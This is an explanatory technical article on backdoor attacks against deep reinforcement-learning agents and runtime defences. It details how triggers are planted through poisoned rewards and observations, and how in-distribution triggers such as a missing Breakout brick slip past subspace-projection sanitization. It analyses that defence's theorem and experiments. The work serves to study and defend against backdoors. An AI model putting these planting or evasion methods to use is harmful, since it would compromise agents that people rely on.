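# Detecting and neutralizing backdoor triggers while a reinforcement-learning agent is running

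## Backdoored agents and what a defender can watch at runtime

Reinforcement learning trains software, called an agent, to make sequences of decisions by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a game, a road or a mobile network, and receives a numerical reward that depends on the results. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network picks the actions. A backdoor attack plants hidden behaviour in that network. The agent performs well in ordinary use but switches to behaviour the attacker chose when a trigger appears in what it observes, such as a sticker in a car's camera view or an odd move by an opponent.

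Some remedies retrain the network to remove the backdoor. Runtime defences leave the network unchanged and work while the agent is running. Some of them alter the observations so that a trigger loses its effect, and others raise an alarm or override an action when something looks abnormal. The Atari game Breakout can illustrate the terms needed to judge how well these defences work.

### Breakout as a running example

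In Breakout, a paddle at the bottom of the screen bats a ball against a wall of bricks. The *state* is everything that determines what happens next: where the ball is and how it moves, where the paddle is, and which bricks remain. The *observation* is what the agent receives, usually the last few frames of the screen. Papers on Atari games often use the two words interchangeably, but an attacker who paints a mark on the image changes the observation without changing the state.

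At each time step the agent takes one of four *actions*: move left, move right, stay put or launch the ball. The *policy* is the rule, here a neural network, that turns an observation into a probability for each action. The agent earns reward for breaking bricks, and the total over an episode (one run from start to finish) is the *return*. Many authors weight later rewards less, writing the return as r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. Only the immediate reward counts when γ = 0, while at γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

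The *value function* V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s if it follows its current policy. Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it first takes action a and then follows that policy. The *advantage* of the action is the difference, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). For example, moving left has a positive advantage when the ball is dropping towards the left. *Actor-critic* training uses two networks, an actor (the policy) and a critic that estimates V. Training shifts the actor towards actions with high advantage and the critic's estimates towards the returns that actually followed. After training, the agent needs only the actor to play the game, so a downloaded agent may come without its critic.

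### How the backdoor gets in

*TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor by altering an agent's observations and rewards during training. In Breakout, the trigger is a 3×3 patch of pixels in the top left corner of the newest frame. At regular intervals during training, the attacker adds the patch to an observation and changes the reward for that step to +1 if the agent takes a chosen target action and −1 otherwise. The penalty matters as much as the bonus because, if every patched step gave a reward of +1, the critic would learn to assign a high value to the patched observations themselves, and the target action would have no advantage over the others.

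An attacker who runs the training as a hired service can also choose the agent's action on steps where the patch appears. A weaker attacker, who only supplies the training environment, has to wait for the agent to try the target action. Both attacks worked. An untargeted version gives a reward of +1 for random actions, so that the agent acts erratically whenever the patch appears.

Poisoning 20,000 of 80 million training states (0.025%) was enough for the targeted attacks. Kiourti and colleagues tested the agents by keeping the patch on screen from a random moment until the agent lost a life. Backdoored agents lasted 20 to 26 states on average, and 20 states is roughly the time between two paddle hits. A normally trained agent lasted 723 states with the same patch in view. Without the patch, the backdoored agents lasted 621 to 741 states and the normal one 613, with standard deviations in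 the hundreds, so a user could hardly tell them apart by watching them play.

Attackers need less access now than in 2019. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) implanted backdoors through a tampered simulator that neither read nor changed the rewards, and triggered one on a physical robot.

Painting pixels still requires control over what the agent observes at deployment. Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021) avoided this requirement in *BACKDOORL*, which uses two-player contests between simulated humanoids or ant-like bodies. The trigger is the opponent standing still for a while. They first trained one agent to win and another to lose as fast as possible. Then they recorded games in which a scripted victim played to win until the trigger and to lose after it, and trained a single network to imitate the recordings. The network has a memory component, so the victim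 keeps failing after the opponent starts moving again.

Across four games, the trigger cut the victim's win rate by 17 to 37 percentage points. The largest drop came in a humanoid race, where the win rate fell from 47.1% to 9.9%. The victim's losses also fell in that race, from 52.2% to 20.8%, because most games now ended in ties, so a defender who counted only losses would have seen an improvement. *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) describes a later variant in which a malicious training partner planted an opponent-triggered backdoor just by playing legal moves against the victim.

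### Kinds of trigger

The Breakout patch is a single-step trigger, complete within one observation, whereas a sequential trigger is a relation among several observations. *A Temporal-Pattern Backdoor Attack to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of three consecutive readings d₁, d₂, d₃ with d₁ − d₂ < 20 and d₃ − d₂ > 10. The readings 50, 35, 48 satisfy both conditions, and 50, 35, 40 do not. No single reading in either series is unusual, so a detector that examines each observation by itself cannot find the trigger.

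Ashcraft and Karra (2021), in *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*, call a trigger in-distribution if the unmodified environment can produce the observations that contain it. In Breakout, such a trigger could be one particular combination of ball speed, direction and position. They tested a cross or T of lava squares as the trigger in a small grid world where the agent must reach a goal without stepping in lava. The agent reached the goal in 97 of 100 clean episodes and walked to the lava pattern in 94 of 100 triggered ones.

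Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, add that the combination must be exceedingly rare in natural play and that the attacker must be able to produce it on purpose. Rarity protects the attacker, because a common pattern would set off the backdoor during the buyer's own tests. Their example in Breakout is a tile missing from the wall. The two distinctions are independent, so a trigger can be both sequential and made of legal moves, as when an opponent stands still.

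### The defender's position

The usual defender has downloaded a policy that would cost too much to train or retrain. Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, compare this user to someone who distrusts a driving policy but can test-drive the car for a few days in an enclosed facility. The test drive yields clean data, a record of normal observations and behaviour. The facility must be closed to attackers, who could otherwise slip triggers into that record. Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *Plan2Cleanse*, do not need clean data, but they do need a simulator for trying out action sequences, which is also a demanding requirement.

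Defenders also differ in how much access they have to the agent. With black-box access, a defender can feed in observations and watch the observations, the actions, the trajectory they form together and any rewards the environment reports. Some interfaces also expose the probability of every action, which some defences need. White-box access adds the weights, the gradients and the activations, which are the outputs of individual neurons as the network processes an observation. If the download includes the critic, the defender can also read its value estimates. A defender with white-box access may still be unable to retrain the agent. Vyas and colleagues, for example, assume a user who has all the weights but lacks the computing power to do much with them.

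### Three questions that papers blur

A defender can ask whether a policy is backdoored, whether an episode is triggered, or whether a single step is triggered. The first is a buyer's question, and *BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) addresses it by trying to reconstruct a trigger from the policy itself, then removing the backdoor through further training. The activation detector that Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis built judges whole episodes. *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) addresses the step-level question, which the defender has to answer without seeing any later step.

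A defender can ask whether a policy is backdoored, whether a trigger is active in the current episode, or whether it is affecting the current step. A method that answers one of these questions may answer another poorly. A backdoored policy may run for a thousand episodes without meeting its trigger, and a detector that needs a whole episode to decide cannot protect that episode. *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) mixes the three levels. It scores a single run by how far its action probabilities stray from clean statistics, prints "Potential Backdoor Detected", which is a claim about the policy, and then overrides individual steps. A success rate for such a system is hard to interpret without knowing which level it measures.

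Detecting a trigger helps only if a fallback, such as a human driver, takes over in time. Sanitization instead tries to remove triggers without first deciding whether one is present. Bharti and colleagues strip from every observation the directions that hardly vary in clean play, on the assumption that triggers lie there. This avoids missed alarms, but it also alters clean observations, which may make the agent play worse.

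### Measuring a defence

The *detection rate* is the share of triggered cases that the detector flags, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of clean cases that it flags. Both depend on what counts as a case. Suppose a detector watches 200 episodes of 500 steps each. The trigger appears in 50 of the episodes, for 20 steps in each, and an episode counts as flagged if the detector flags any step in it. The counts below are invented.

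| Unit | Triggered, flagged | Triggered, missed | Clean, flagged | Clean, passed | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 400 | 600 | 99 | 98,901 | 40% | 0.1% |
| Episodes | 45 | 5 | 30 | 120 | 90% | 20% |

Both rows describe the same detector on the same data. Measured by step, it appears to have low sensitivity and very few false alarms, but measured by episode, it catches nearly every attack and flags one clean run in five. Agents with memory are also harder to label, because a trigger can affect their behavior after it ends. If the opponent stood still at step 50 and the victim is still playing to lose at step 90, an alarm at step 90 technically counts as a false positive, even though it is a useful warning.

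Both rates also depend on the alarm threshold. *AUROC* summarizes a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random triggered case scores as more suspicious than a random clean case. If two triggered cases score 0.9 and 0.6 and three clean ones score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the triggered case scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Chance gives 0.5. AUROC is useful for comparing detectors, but it averages over thresholds that no operator would tolerate, so a detector with a high AUROC can still be unusable at the false-positive rate a deployment allows.

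The natural measure of neutralization is *return recovery*, the share of the lost return that the defence restores. If a policy scores 400 in clean Breakout, 20 with the trigger on screen, and 305 with both the trigger and the defence, recovery is (305 − 20) / (400 − 20), or 75%. Evaluations should also report the score with the defence on and no trigger present, since most of a deployment should run under those conditions.

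### Why a triggered step is hard to recognise

When a backdoored image classifier labels a stop sign as a speed limit, anyone who sees the image can tell that the label is wrong. A game-playing agent's actions have no such correct labels to check against. In Breakout, almost any paddle movement is harmless while the ball is travelling up towards the bricks, but the same movement twenty frames later loses a life. Kiourti and colleagues encountered this problem when they considered adapting a defence from image classification that discards suspicious training samples and retrains on the rest. Retraining that way requires a correct label for each remaining sample, and they had only the backdoored policy's distribution over actions.

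The triggered action can even give a higher reward at first. Bharti and colleagues construct a small example in which going left from the starting state earns nothing immediately but γ/(1 − γ) in the long run, while going right earns 1 at once and nothing afterwards. With γ = 0.99, going left is worth 99 and going right is worth 1. A single trigger at the first step sends the agent right, and the attacker never has to act again. The reward on that step is higher than going left would have given, so it looks like an improvement.

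A drop in return takes time to appear and is often weak evidence of a trigger. In Wang and colleagues' ant race, the victim lost 73.8% of triggered games, but it also lost 45.0% of clean games against an evenly matched opponent. A defender who put the probability of a trigger at 50% before the game should raise it only to about 62% after seeing a loss.

The critic's value estimate is meant to predict the return before it arrives, but in TrojDRL it may well give no warning that the agent is about to lose a life. The critic learned from the same falsified rewards as the actor, and those rewards were +1 for the target action whenever the patch was present.

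## The theorem behind projecting observations onto a clean subspace

Bharti and colleagues sanitize observations by projecting them onto a clean subspace, and they prove a limit on how much return an attacker can still take away. This defense can act before a reward or value estimate drops.

### The projection procedure

An observation made of D numbers is a point in D-dimensional space. The Breakout agent in their experiments receives four frames of 84×84 pixels, so D = 28,224. Normal play reaches only a thin slice of that space, because the side walls never change and the pixels of a brick vanish together. The defence finds the directions along which clean observations vary and deletes the rest:

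1. Run the downloaded policy for n episodes in an environment without triggers, and keep one observation from each, so that the samples are independent.
2. Compute the covariance matrix Σₙ, a D×D table of how strongly each pair of numbers varies together. It is the average of s sᵀ over the samples s.
3. Find the eigenvectors of Σₙ, which are perpendicular directions, and their eigenvalues, which measure the variance of the clean samples along each direction.
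4. Keep the d eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Their span is the *safe subspace*, and the directions perpendicular to it form the *complement*.
5. During deployment, replace each observation by its projection onto the safe subspace, and let the unchanged policy act on the result.

The formula in step 2 assumes observations average to zero. If they do not, the defender first subtracts the mean. In practice, about 2n correlated observations worked as well as n independent ones. To choose d, Bharti and colleagues looked for a sharp drop in the eigenvalues and kept every direction with an eigenvalue of at least 10⁻¹⁰. If d is too small, the policy loses information it needs, and if d is too large, triggers can remain after the projection.

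Suppose an agent observes two numbers, and the defender collects the clean observations (3.7, 3.4), (4.3, 2.6), (−3.7, −3.4) and (−4.3, −2.6). The covariance matrix has rows (16.09, 11.88) and (11.88, 9.16). Its eigenvectors are (0.8, 0.6), with variance 25, and (−0.6, 0.8), with variance 0.25. With d = 1, the safe subspace is the line through (0.8, 0.6), and the position of an observation (x, y) along that line is 0.8x + 0.6y.

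Now an attacker adds the trigger (−6, 8), which lies in the complement and has length 10. The observation (3.7, 3.4) becomes (−2.3, 11.4). Its position along the line is 5, so the policy receives 5 × (0.8, 0.6) = (4, 3). The position is also 5 without the trigger, so the trigger has no effect on what the policy receives. The defence does have a small drawback, since the policy receives (4, 3) instead of the clean observation (3.7, 3.4). The *residual*, the length of the part that projection removes, is 0.5 for the clean observation and 10.5 for the triggered one, so it can also serve as an alarm signal.

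Projection only partly removes a trigger that has components in both the safe subspace and its complement. Adding (0, 10) to (3.7, 3.4) gives (3.7, 13.4), which projects to (8.8, 6.6). Projection removes the 8 units of the trigger in the complement and leaves the 6 units in the safe subspace. The trigger (−8, −6) lies wholly in the safe subspace, and adding it to (3.7, 3.4) gives (−4.3, −2.6), which is one of the defender's clean samples.

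Finding the eigenvectors takes on the order of D³ operations and is done once, while each projection takes about D². For Breakout, that is roughly 2 × 10¹³ operations before deployment and 800 million per step. The projection matrix takes up about 3.2 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. *ORAN-DEFEND* (Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to agents that control mobile networks, and reduced the operations per step to the order of D × d by storing only the d kept directions. With D = 160 and d = 20, this takes 6,400 multiplications instead of 25,600. In Breakout, where d is about 20,000, storing only the kept directions would be slower than using the full matrix. Vyas and colleagues report that sanitizing their Breakout agent took several days, longer than training it. The operation counts are too small to explain this, so much of the time was probably spent playing tens of thousands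 of clean episodes.

### Undoing a one-step attack

The toy problem in which a single triggered step cuts the return from 99 to 1 also illustrates the geometry. Each state is a point in the plane, and every state the agent can reach in normal play lies on the horizontal axis, which is the safe subspace. The attacker hides harmful behaviour at points above the axis, where clean tests will not find it.

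The agent starts at a point F on the axis, where the right choice is to go left. The attacker shifts the observation upwards, so the agent perceives a point B instead, where the backdoored policy goes right. The true state is still F, so the agent loses its long-run return by making that one move. Projection deletes the vertical coordinate, so the agent perceives F again and goes left. Projection doesn't affect normal play, because clean observations have no vertical component.

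### What the theorem assumes

The theorem concerns a policy that is optimal on clean observations. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is γ, so no return can exceed 1/(1 − γ). Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_D be the eigenvalues of Σ, the true covariance that a defender would find with unlimited clean data.

The central assumption is that every trigger lies in the complement of the safe subspace. The attacker may choose a different trigger at every step, based on everything that has happened so far, but may not change the observation along any direction in the safe subspace. Vyas and colleagues object that this limits the attacker to triggers that clearly do not belong in the environment.

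The policy must also be *L-Lipschitz*, which means that similar observations produce similar action probabilities: ‖π(s) − π(s′)‖₁ ≤ L‖s − s′‖₂. The left side is the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of action probabilities. It ranges from 0, when they are identical, to 2, when they have no action in common. The right side is L times the ordinary distance between the observations. A trigger that switches the agent completely from one action to another must therefore have length at least 2/L. Neural networks that output probabilities usually satisfy the condition for some L, though L may be large. A policy that always takes its highest-scoring action does not, because a tiny change in the observation can flip the action.

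Triggered observations must have an average length of at most B at every time step, so the attacker can use a very large trigger occasionally but not routinely. Clean observations must be *sub-Gaussian*, which means that values far from the average are about as rare as in a bell curve. The constant K measures how heavy the tails are relative to the spread. Clean observations' components in the complement must also be bounded, although that bound does not appear in the result.

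Finally, there must be an *eigengap*, g = λ_d − λ_{d+1} > 0. Without one, the data do not determine which directions are safe.

### Theorem 4

Let V* be the optimal return in the clean environment, and V_def the expected return of the projected policy under attack. Choose an error ε > 0 and a failure probability p > 0. If the number of clean samples satisfies

n ≥ C · d · B² · L² · K⁴ · ‖Σ‖² · (D + log(2/p)) / (g² · (1 − γ)⁴ · ε²),

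then with probability at least 1 − p,

V* − V_def ≤ L/(1 − γ)² · √(λ_{d+1} + … + λ_D) + ε.

Here ‖Σ‖ is the largest eigenvalue, λ₁, and C is a fixed constant whose value the paper does not give.

The square-root term is the *approximation error*, which comes from deleting whatever clean observations contain in the complement. More data cannot reduce it, but it vanishes if clean observations never vary there. The *estimation error* ε arises because the defender has to estimate the safe subspace from samples. It shrinks as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many samples. Requiring more certainty barely increases ε, since p = 0.05 adds only 3.7 to D.

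The paper's abstract gives the number of samples as O(D/((1 − γ)⁴ε²)), which omits both d and the eigengap. Uddin and colleagues restate the result with the eigengap but without d. Leaving out d matters in Breakout, where d multiplies the required number of samples by about 20,000.

### How the proof works

The proof splits the lost return into three differences by introducing an ideal defender, who knows the true safe subspace:

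- the loss from ideal projection when there is no attack
- the further loss when an attacker adds triggers to the ideally projected policy
- the further loss from using the estimated subspace instead of the true one.

The loss from triggers under ideal projection is exactly zero. If P is the true projection, s a clean observation and f the trigger, then P(s + f) = Ps + Pf = Ps, because f is perpendicular to everything that P keeps. The policy receives the same input with or without the trigger, so it chooses its actions with the same probabilities. A trigger affects the environment only through the agent's actions, so the return is also the same. This holds for a trigger of any size, even if the attacker adapts it to the whole history.

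To bound the loss from ideal projection, Bharti and colleagues use the *performance difference lemma*, a standard result in reinforcement learning. For two policies π and π′, it states that

V^π − V^π′ = 1/(1 − γ) · E[Q^π′(s, π(s)) − V^π′(s)],

where the average runs over the states that π visits, with later ones weighted less. The idea is to start with an agent that follows π′ throughout, then switch its first step to π, then its second, and so on. Each switch changes the return by the advantage of π's action, judged by someone who expects to follow π′ afterwards. Adding up the changes gives the whole difference.

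Here π is the original policy and π′ is the same policy acting on projected observations. On any one step, replacing π with π′ can change the return by at most the L1 distance between their action probabilities times the largest possible value of Q, which is 1/(1 − γ). Multiplying this largest value by the factor in front of the lemma gives 1/(1 − γ)². The Lipschitz condition bounds the difference in action probabilities by L times the residual. The average squared residual is the total variance that projection removes, λ_{d+1} + … + λ_D, and the average residual cannot exceed the square root of that total. In the two-number example, the total is 0.25 and its square root is 0.5, exactly the distance each clean observation moved.

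A similar argument bounds the loss from estimation, but with triggers present. If Pₙ is the estimated projection, the policy's input shifts by (P − Pₙ)(s + f), whose average length is at most B‖P − Pₙ‖. The loss is therefore at most BL/(1 − γ)² · ‖P − Pₙ‖. Trigger size must be limited here because the estimated subspace tilts slightly away from the true one, which lets a fraction of the trigger through. In the two-number example, a one-degree tilt would let through a component of length 0.17 from a trigger of length 10, and one of length 17 from a trigger of length 1,000.

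It remains to bound the tilt. The *Davis–Kahan theorem* limits how far eigenvectors can turn when a matrix changes slightly. Bharti and colleagues use a version by Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, which depends on the gap between the true eigenvalues and not on the estimated ones. It gives

‖P − Pₙ‖ ≤ 2√(2d)/g · ‖Σₙ − Σ‖.

A standard result on sub-Gaussian data then bounds the covariance error ‖Σₙ − Σ‖ by a constant times K²‖Σ‖√((D + log(2/p))/n), provided n is much larger than D. Requiring the resulting loss to be at most ε and solving for n gives the sample size in the theorem.

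The factor d looks avoidable. The proof uses a version of Davis–Kahan that bounds the combined size of the sines of all d angles between the subspaces, and this can grow with √d. But *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) shows that ‖P − Pₙ‖ equals the sine of the largest angle alone, and includes a bound on that angle without √d. The bound applies when the covariance error is below about 29% of the eigengap, which any useful guarantee would require anyway. With this bound, the sample size no longer depends on d, which matches the abstract.

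The bound has to depend on the eigengap. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* gives an example in which two directions have variances 1 + h and 1 − h. However small h is, an error in the covariance of about the same size can turn the leading direction by 45 degrees. A defender with d = 1 would then let through about 71% of a trigger that the projection should have removed.

### Putting Breakout's numbers into the bound

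Bharti and colleagues place the drop in Breakout's eigenvalues near d = 20,000. They give no discount factor for the game, but 0.99 is a common choice, and it makes the largest possible return 100. Suppose the defender will accept an estimation error of 10. With every unknown constant set to 1, the theorem requires

20,000 × 28,224 / (0.01⁴ × 10²) ≈ 5.6 × 10¹⁴ samples.

The experiment used 32,768 samples, about 17 billion times fewer than the theorem requires. At one clean episode per second, collecting the required number would take 18 million years. Even a defender willing to lose the entire return of 100 would need 5.6 × 10¹² samples. The long horizon explains only part of this requirement. With γ = 0, so that only the immediate reward counts, and a permitted loss of 0.1 out of 1, the formula still requires 5.6 × 10¹⁰ samples.

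Most of the constants are probably larger than 1, and only C is impossible to judge. If an attacker keeps a trigger on screen and uses it to change the action completely, BL is at least about 2, because a trigger of length t requires L ≥ 2/t and makes the average triggered observation at least about t long. The ratio ‖Σ‖/g cannot fall below 1, and equals 1 only if clean observations vary equally along all 20,000 kept directions and not at all along the others. K may be the most damaging, because a pixel that lights up in one frame out of a thousand, as the ball passes over it, has tails heavy enough to make K about 12 and K⁴ about 20,000.

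Removing the avoidable factor d lowers the requirement to 2.8 × 10¹⁰, still about 860,000 times the experiment's sample. One can also replace D with the *effective rank*, the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest, which is often much smaller than D. But a small effective rank means that most of the 20,000 kept directions have very little variance, so the eigengap is small compared with ‖Σ‖. Because the formula squares the gap, the requirement cannot fall below about 2 × 10¹⁰ for any set of eigenvalues.

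The proof also doesn't cover the experiment, because it assumes that n is much larger than D. With 32,768 samples in 28,224 dimensions, n is only 1.16 times D. The experiment's numbers would give a bound of ‖P − Pₙ‖ ≤ 371, but two projections can never be more than 1 apart. Keeping the loss below 10 would require a distance of at most 0.001, or a tilt of less than 0.06 degrees.

The approximation error is also hard to keep small, because at γ = 0.99 it equals 10,000 × L times the square root of the discarded variance. With L = 1, the discarded variance has to be below 10⁻⁴ for the bound to guarantee any return, and below 10⁻⁶ for a loss of at most 10. Breakout may meet the stricter condition, since each of the 8,224 discarded directions had a measured variance below 10⁻¹⁰. Their total is therefore less than about 8.2 × 10⁻⁷, which gives an approximation error of at most 9.1. However, these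 variances were measured on a sample, and a screen that the agent rarely reaches could add more.

Uddin and colleagues worked with telemetry from a mobile network. Each observation had 160 numbers, each scaled to a variance of 1, and they also used γ = 0.99. Even when they kept 80 directions, the discarded variance was 0.69, or 0.4% of the total. With L = 1, this gives an approximation error of about 8,300, far above the theorem's largest possible return of 100. A smaller L does not help, because bringing the error below 100 would require an L of about 0.012, and no trigger shorter than 166 could then switch the action completely. A typical clean observation in that data has a length of only about 13. Moreover, their agent is a deep Q-network, which normally takes the action with the highest estimated value and so has no finite L.

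With the other constants set to 1, the theorem as Uddin and colleagues state it would require 160 million samples for an error of 10. Yet even with n = 8, the defence recovered all of the lost return against triggers confined to the complement of the clean subspace.

### Why far fewer samples can be enough

If clean observations have exactly zero variance in the complement, every clean sample lies in the safe subspace, and so does every direction in which the samples vary. A defender who keeps only those directions completely removes any trigger in the complement, even with a handful of samples. Collecting more samples restores the parts of clean observations that the early ones missed. Once the defender has d linearly independent samples, the estimated subspace is exactly the true one, so the error reaches zero at a finite number of samples instead of shrinking gradually as 1/√n. For Breakout,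 that number is at least 20,000, close to the number used in the experiment.

The theorem cannot use this because it bounds ‖Σₙ − Σ‖, the error in the whole covariance matrix. A defender may misjudge how much the ball's position varies and still know that the side wall never changes. The Davis–Kahan step assumes the worst case, in which an error in the covariance rotates the subspace as far as an error of that size can. Tran and Vu (2025) point out in *Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition* that the classical theorem is sharp, so no better bound holds for every possible error. They obtain a better bound for errors unrelated to the structure of the original matrix.

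Noisier data, such as telemetry, need a different explanation. In *Non-asymptotic upper bounds for the reconstruction error of PCA*, Reiss and Wahl (2016) study the same procedure, principal component analysis (PCA), but measure its reconstruction error, meaning how far its output is from the clean data. They show that this error can stay small even when the estimated subspace is far from the true one. If the 20th and 21st directions have nearly equal variance, PCA may mix them up when the sample is small, but keeping one preserves almost as much information as keeping the other. *High-probability bounds for the reconstruction error of PCA* (2019) proves, without requiring an eigengap, that when the eigenvalues fall off quickly enough, the reconstruction error shrinks at the best possible rate as d grows, for any d up to a fixed fraction of n. By contrast, the Davis–Kahan bound typically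 gets worse as d increases.

These results explain why the policy can still play well on projected observations, but they are much less informative about security. An attacker who knows that the defender has kept the 21st direction instead of the 20th can put the trigger in the 21st. The distance between the subspaces therefore affects security against such an attacker, even when it doesn't affect clean play.

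The factor 1/(1 − γ)² is also very pessimistic, because it allows for small changes in the action probabilities to put the whole future return at risk at every step. The toy problem has one such decision, but in Breakout most paddle movements are harmless while the ball is travelling upwards.

A defender therefore cannot use Theorem 4 to decide how many samples to collect or to certify that a particular agent is safe. The useful part of the proof is the exact cancellation, P(s + f) = Ps, which explains why projection works against any trigger in the complement, even if the defender doesn't know what the trigger looks like. The cancellation requires the whole trigger to lie in the complement. If a component of length ℓ lies in the safe subspace, the same proof allows an additional loss of up to Lℓ/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.99 and L = 1, keeping this below 10 would require ℓ to be under 0.001. The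 missing brick that Vyas and colleagues used as a trigger in Breakout remained after projection and still activated the backdoor.

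## Game experiments on sanitizing observations

Bharti and colleagues tested projection on agents playing two Atari games, Boxing and Breakout. They backdoored the agents by poisoning the rewards. Projection restored the clean score in both games, but later tests had worse results, including one that used nearly the same trigger.

### Boxing and Breakout

The Boxing agent receives 32 numbers instead of the screen image. They are eight bytes of the game's memory from each of the last four time steps. One of these numbers comes from a byte that the game never uses, so it is always 0 in clean play. The trigger sets it to 255, and the agent then walks up to its opponent and takes punches without fighting back.

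The Breakout agent can move left, move right or stay put. The trigger is a 6×6 square near the top left of the arena. When it appears, the agent stops moving and soon loses its lives.

Bharti and colleagues built the projection from different numbers of samples n, ranging from 1 to 24 in Boxing and from 2,048 to 36,864 in Breakout. For each n, they ran four trials of five episodes with the trigger active. The score rose with n until it matched the undefended agent's score without the trigger. These ranges fit the argument that about d independent samples are enough, since d was 24 in Boxing and about 20,000 in Breakout.

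The plots omit the defended agent's score when there is no trigger. This omission matters less if projection removes the whole trigger, because the triggered score then also shows how much projection harms clean play.

They also varied d, using 40 samples in Boxing and 32,768 in Breakout. The best scores came near d = 24 and d = 20,000, and performance fell on either side, as expected. In Boxing, d = 32 would keep everything, so projection would do nothing. Between 24 and 32, the defender can only guess which of the last eight directions the attacker has used, because all eight have practically no variance in the clean data.

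### What the eigenvalue cutoff discards

Very little falls below the 10⁻¹⁰ cutoff that Bharti and colleagues used to choose d. If brightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for white, a pixel that turns white in one of 32,768 samples has a variance of about 3 × 10⁻⁵. A pixel that changes by a single grey level out of 255 in one sample has a variance of 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is still above the cutoff.

The cutoff therefore discards almost only directions along which the clean samples never varied. Some of these are pixels that never change. Others are patterns in which pixels that always change together in clean play would change separately. If a brick covers ten pixels that vanish together, clean play varies along one direction (the whole brick) and never along the other nine, such as the left half vanishing while the right half stays.

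This makes Boxing an especially easy test, because a projection built from a single sample would remove the trigger. The rising curve therefore measures only how much of the game the agent recovers.

### A missing brick

Vyas and colleagues kept the training attack from TrojDRL and changed the trigger to a brick missing from Breakout's wall. They first checked that projection worked against a white square in the corner. It did, and the defended agent even scored above its clean baseline. (They describe the square as 3×3 pixels, although Bharti and colleagues give 6×6.)

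Projection did not restore performance against the missing-brick trigger at any sample size tested. With 32,768 samples, changing d, the number of directions kept, did not restore it either. The score rose slightly when d exceeded 25,000 but showed no clear further gain up to 28,000, the largest value tested. Better removal of the trigger cannot explain this rise, because keeping more directions can only let more of the trigger through.

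Projection onto the safe subspace can leave a trigger unchanged even if the trigger never appears in clean play. For a wall of two bricks, one above the other, each state can be written as a pair with the upper brick first, using 1 for a brick that is present and 0 for one that is gone. If the ball always breaks the lower brick first, clean play produces (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0), but never the trigger (0, 1), a hole above an intact brick. However, (0, 1) is (1, 1) minus (1, 0), and a subspace that contains two points also contains their difference, so the safe subspace is the whole plane. Projection therefore returns the trigger unchanged with a residual of zero, and an alarm based on the residual would miss it too.

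Projection depends only on which directions vary in clean play, not on which combinations occur. An in-distribution trigger is by definition a rare combination of ordinary elements, so this weakness extends well beyond Breakout.

Lowering d does not solve the problem, because bricks vary far more than the ball does. Suppose a brick covers ten pixels in each of the four frames and is gone in half of the clean samples. The variance along the brick's direction is then 40 × 0.25 = 10. A pixel that the ball crosses in one frame out of a thousand has a variance of about 0.001. A defender who kept lowering d would therefore hide the ball from the agent long before the brick disappeared.

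The same difficulty arises when observations contain only a few numbers. *TooBadRL* (2025), which proposes a new attack, reports that projection lowered the attack's combined score for stealth and success by less than 6% in each of four control tasks. One of them is Pendulum, whose observation has three numbers that all vary in normal play, so projection has almost nothing to discard. By contrast, when triggers lay in the complement, Uddin and colleagues got full recovery across four families of attack. The trigger's location therefore seems to matter much more than how the attacker planted the backdoor.

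### A re-run that halved the clean score

The BehaviorGuard paper includes a less expected failure of projection. Yu and colleagues ran projection as a baseline on three Atari games, using TrojDRL's 3×3 patch, which is close to the trigger that projection had removed in 2022. They averaged each score over 1,000 episodes. The last column below is the share of the lost return that projection restored.

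| Game | Clean, undefended | Clean, projected | Triggered, undefended | Triggered, projected | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 445.3 | 212.2 | 33.1 | 220.7 | 46% |
| Space Invaders | 722.2 | 281.8 | 114.1 | 428.9 | 52% |
| Seaquest | 1,662.8 | 901.5 | 141.2 | 825.1 | 45% |

In Breakout, projection neutralized the trigger, since the defended agent scored about the same with and without it. But both scores were less than half of what the undefended agent earned in clean play, so a user who was never attacked would have lost 52% of the return with no benefit. Seaquest shows much the same pattern. In Space Invaders, however, the defended agent scored much higher with the trigger than without it. Complete removal of the trigger would have made the two scores equal, and a gap of 147 points over 1,000 episodes is too large to be chance. Either part of the trigger remained or the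 two runs differed in some other way.

The small number of test episodes in 2022 cannot explain the disagreement. Bharti and colleagues used only 20 episodes for each point. With the spread that Yu and colleagues report for Breakout, an average over 20 episodes has a standard error of about 28, so a fall from 445 to 212 would have been obvious.

The amount of calibration data is a better candidate. In a separate timing test, Yu and colleagues gave projection only ten clean episodes of at most 2,000 steps each. They do not state how many episodes they used for the main scores, but they may well have used ten there too, because they describe the timing runs as following each method's standard workflow.

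Ten episodes would produce this kind of result. They yield at most 20,000 observations, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical. If two correlated observations are worth one independent observation, the episodes provide the equivalent of at most 10,000 independent observations, while the game needs about 20,000 directions. The projection would delete parts of the game that the ten episodes had not shown, such as unusual patterns of broken bricks. It would still remove the patch, because the patch never appeared in the clean data.

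Too little data is therefore the most likely explanation, but the different agents or the choice of d, which Yu and colleagues do not explain, could also be responsible. Repeating the main test with tens of thousands of clean episodes would show whether too little data was the cause.

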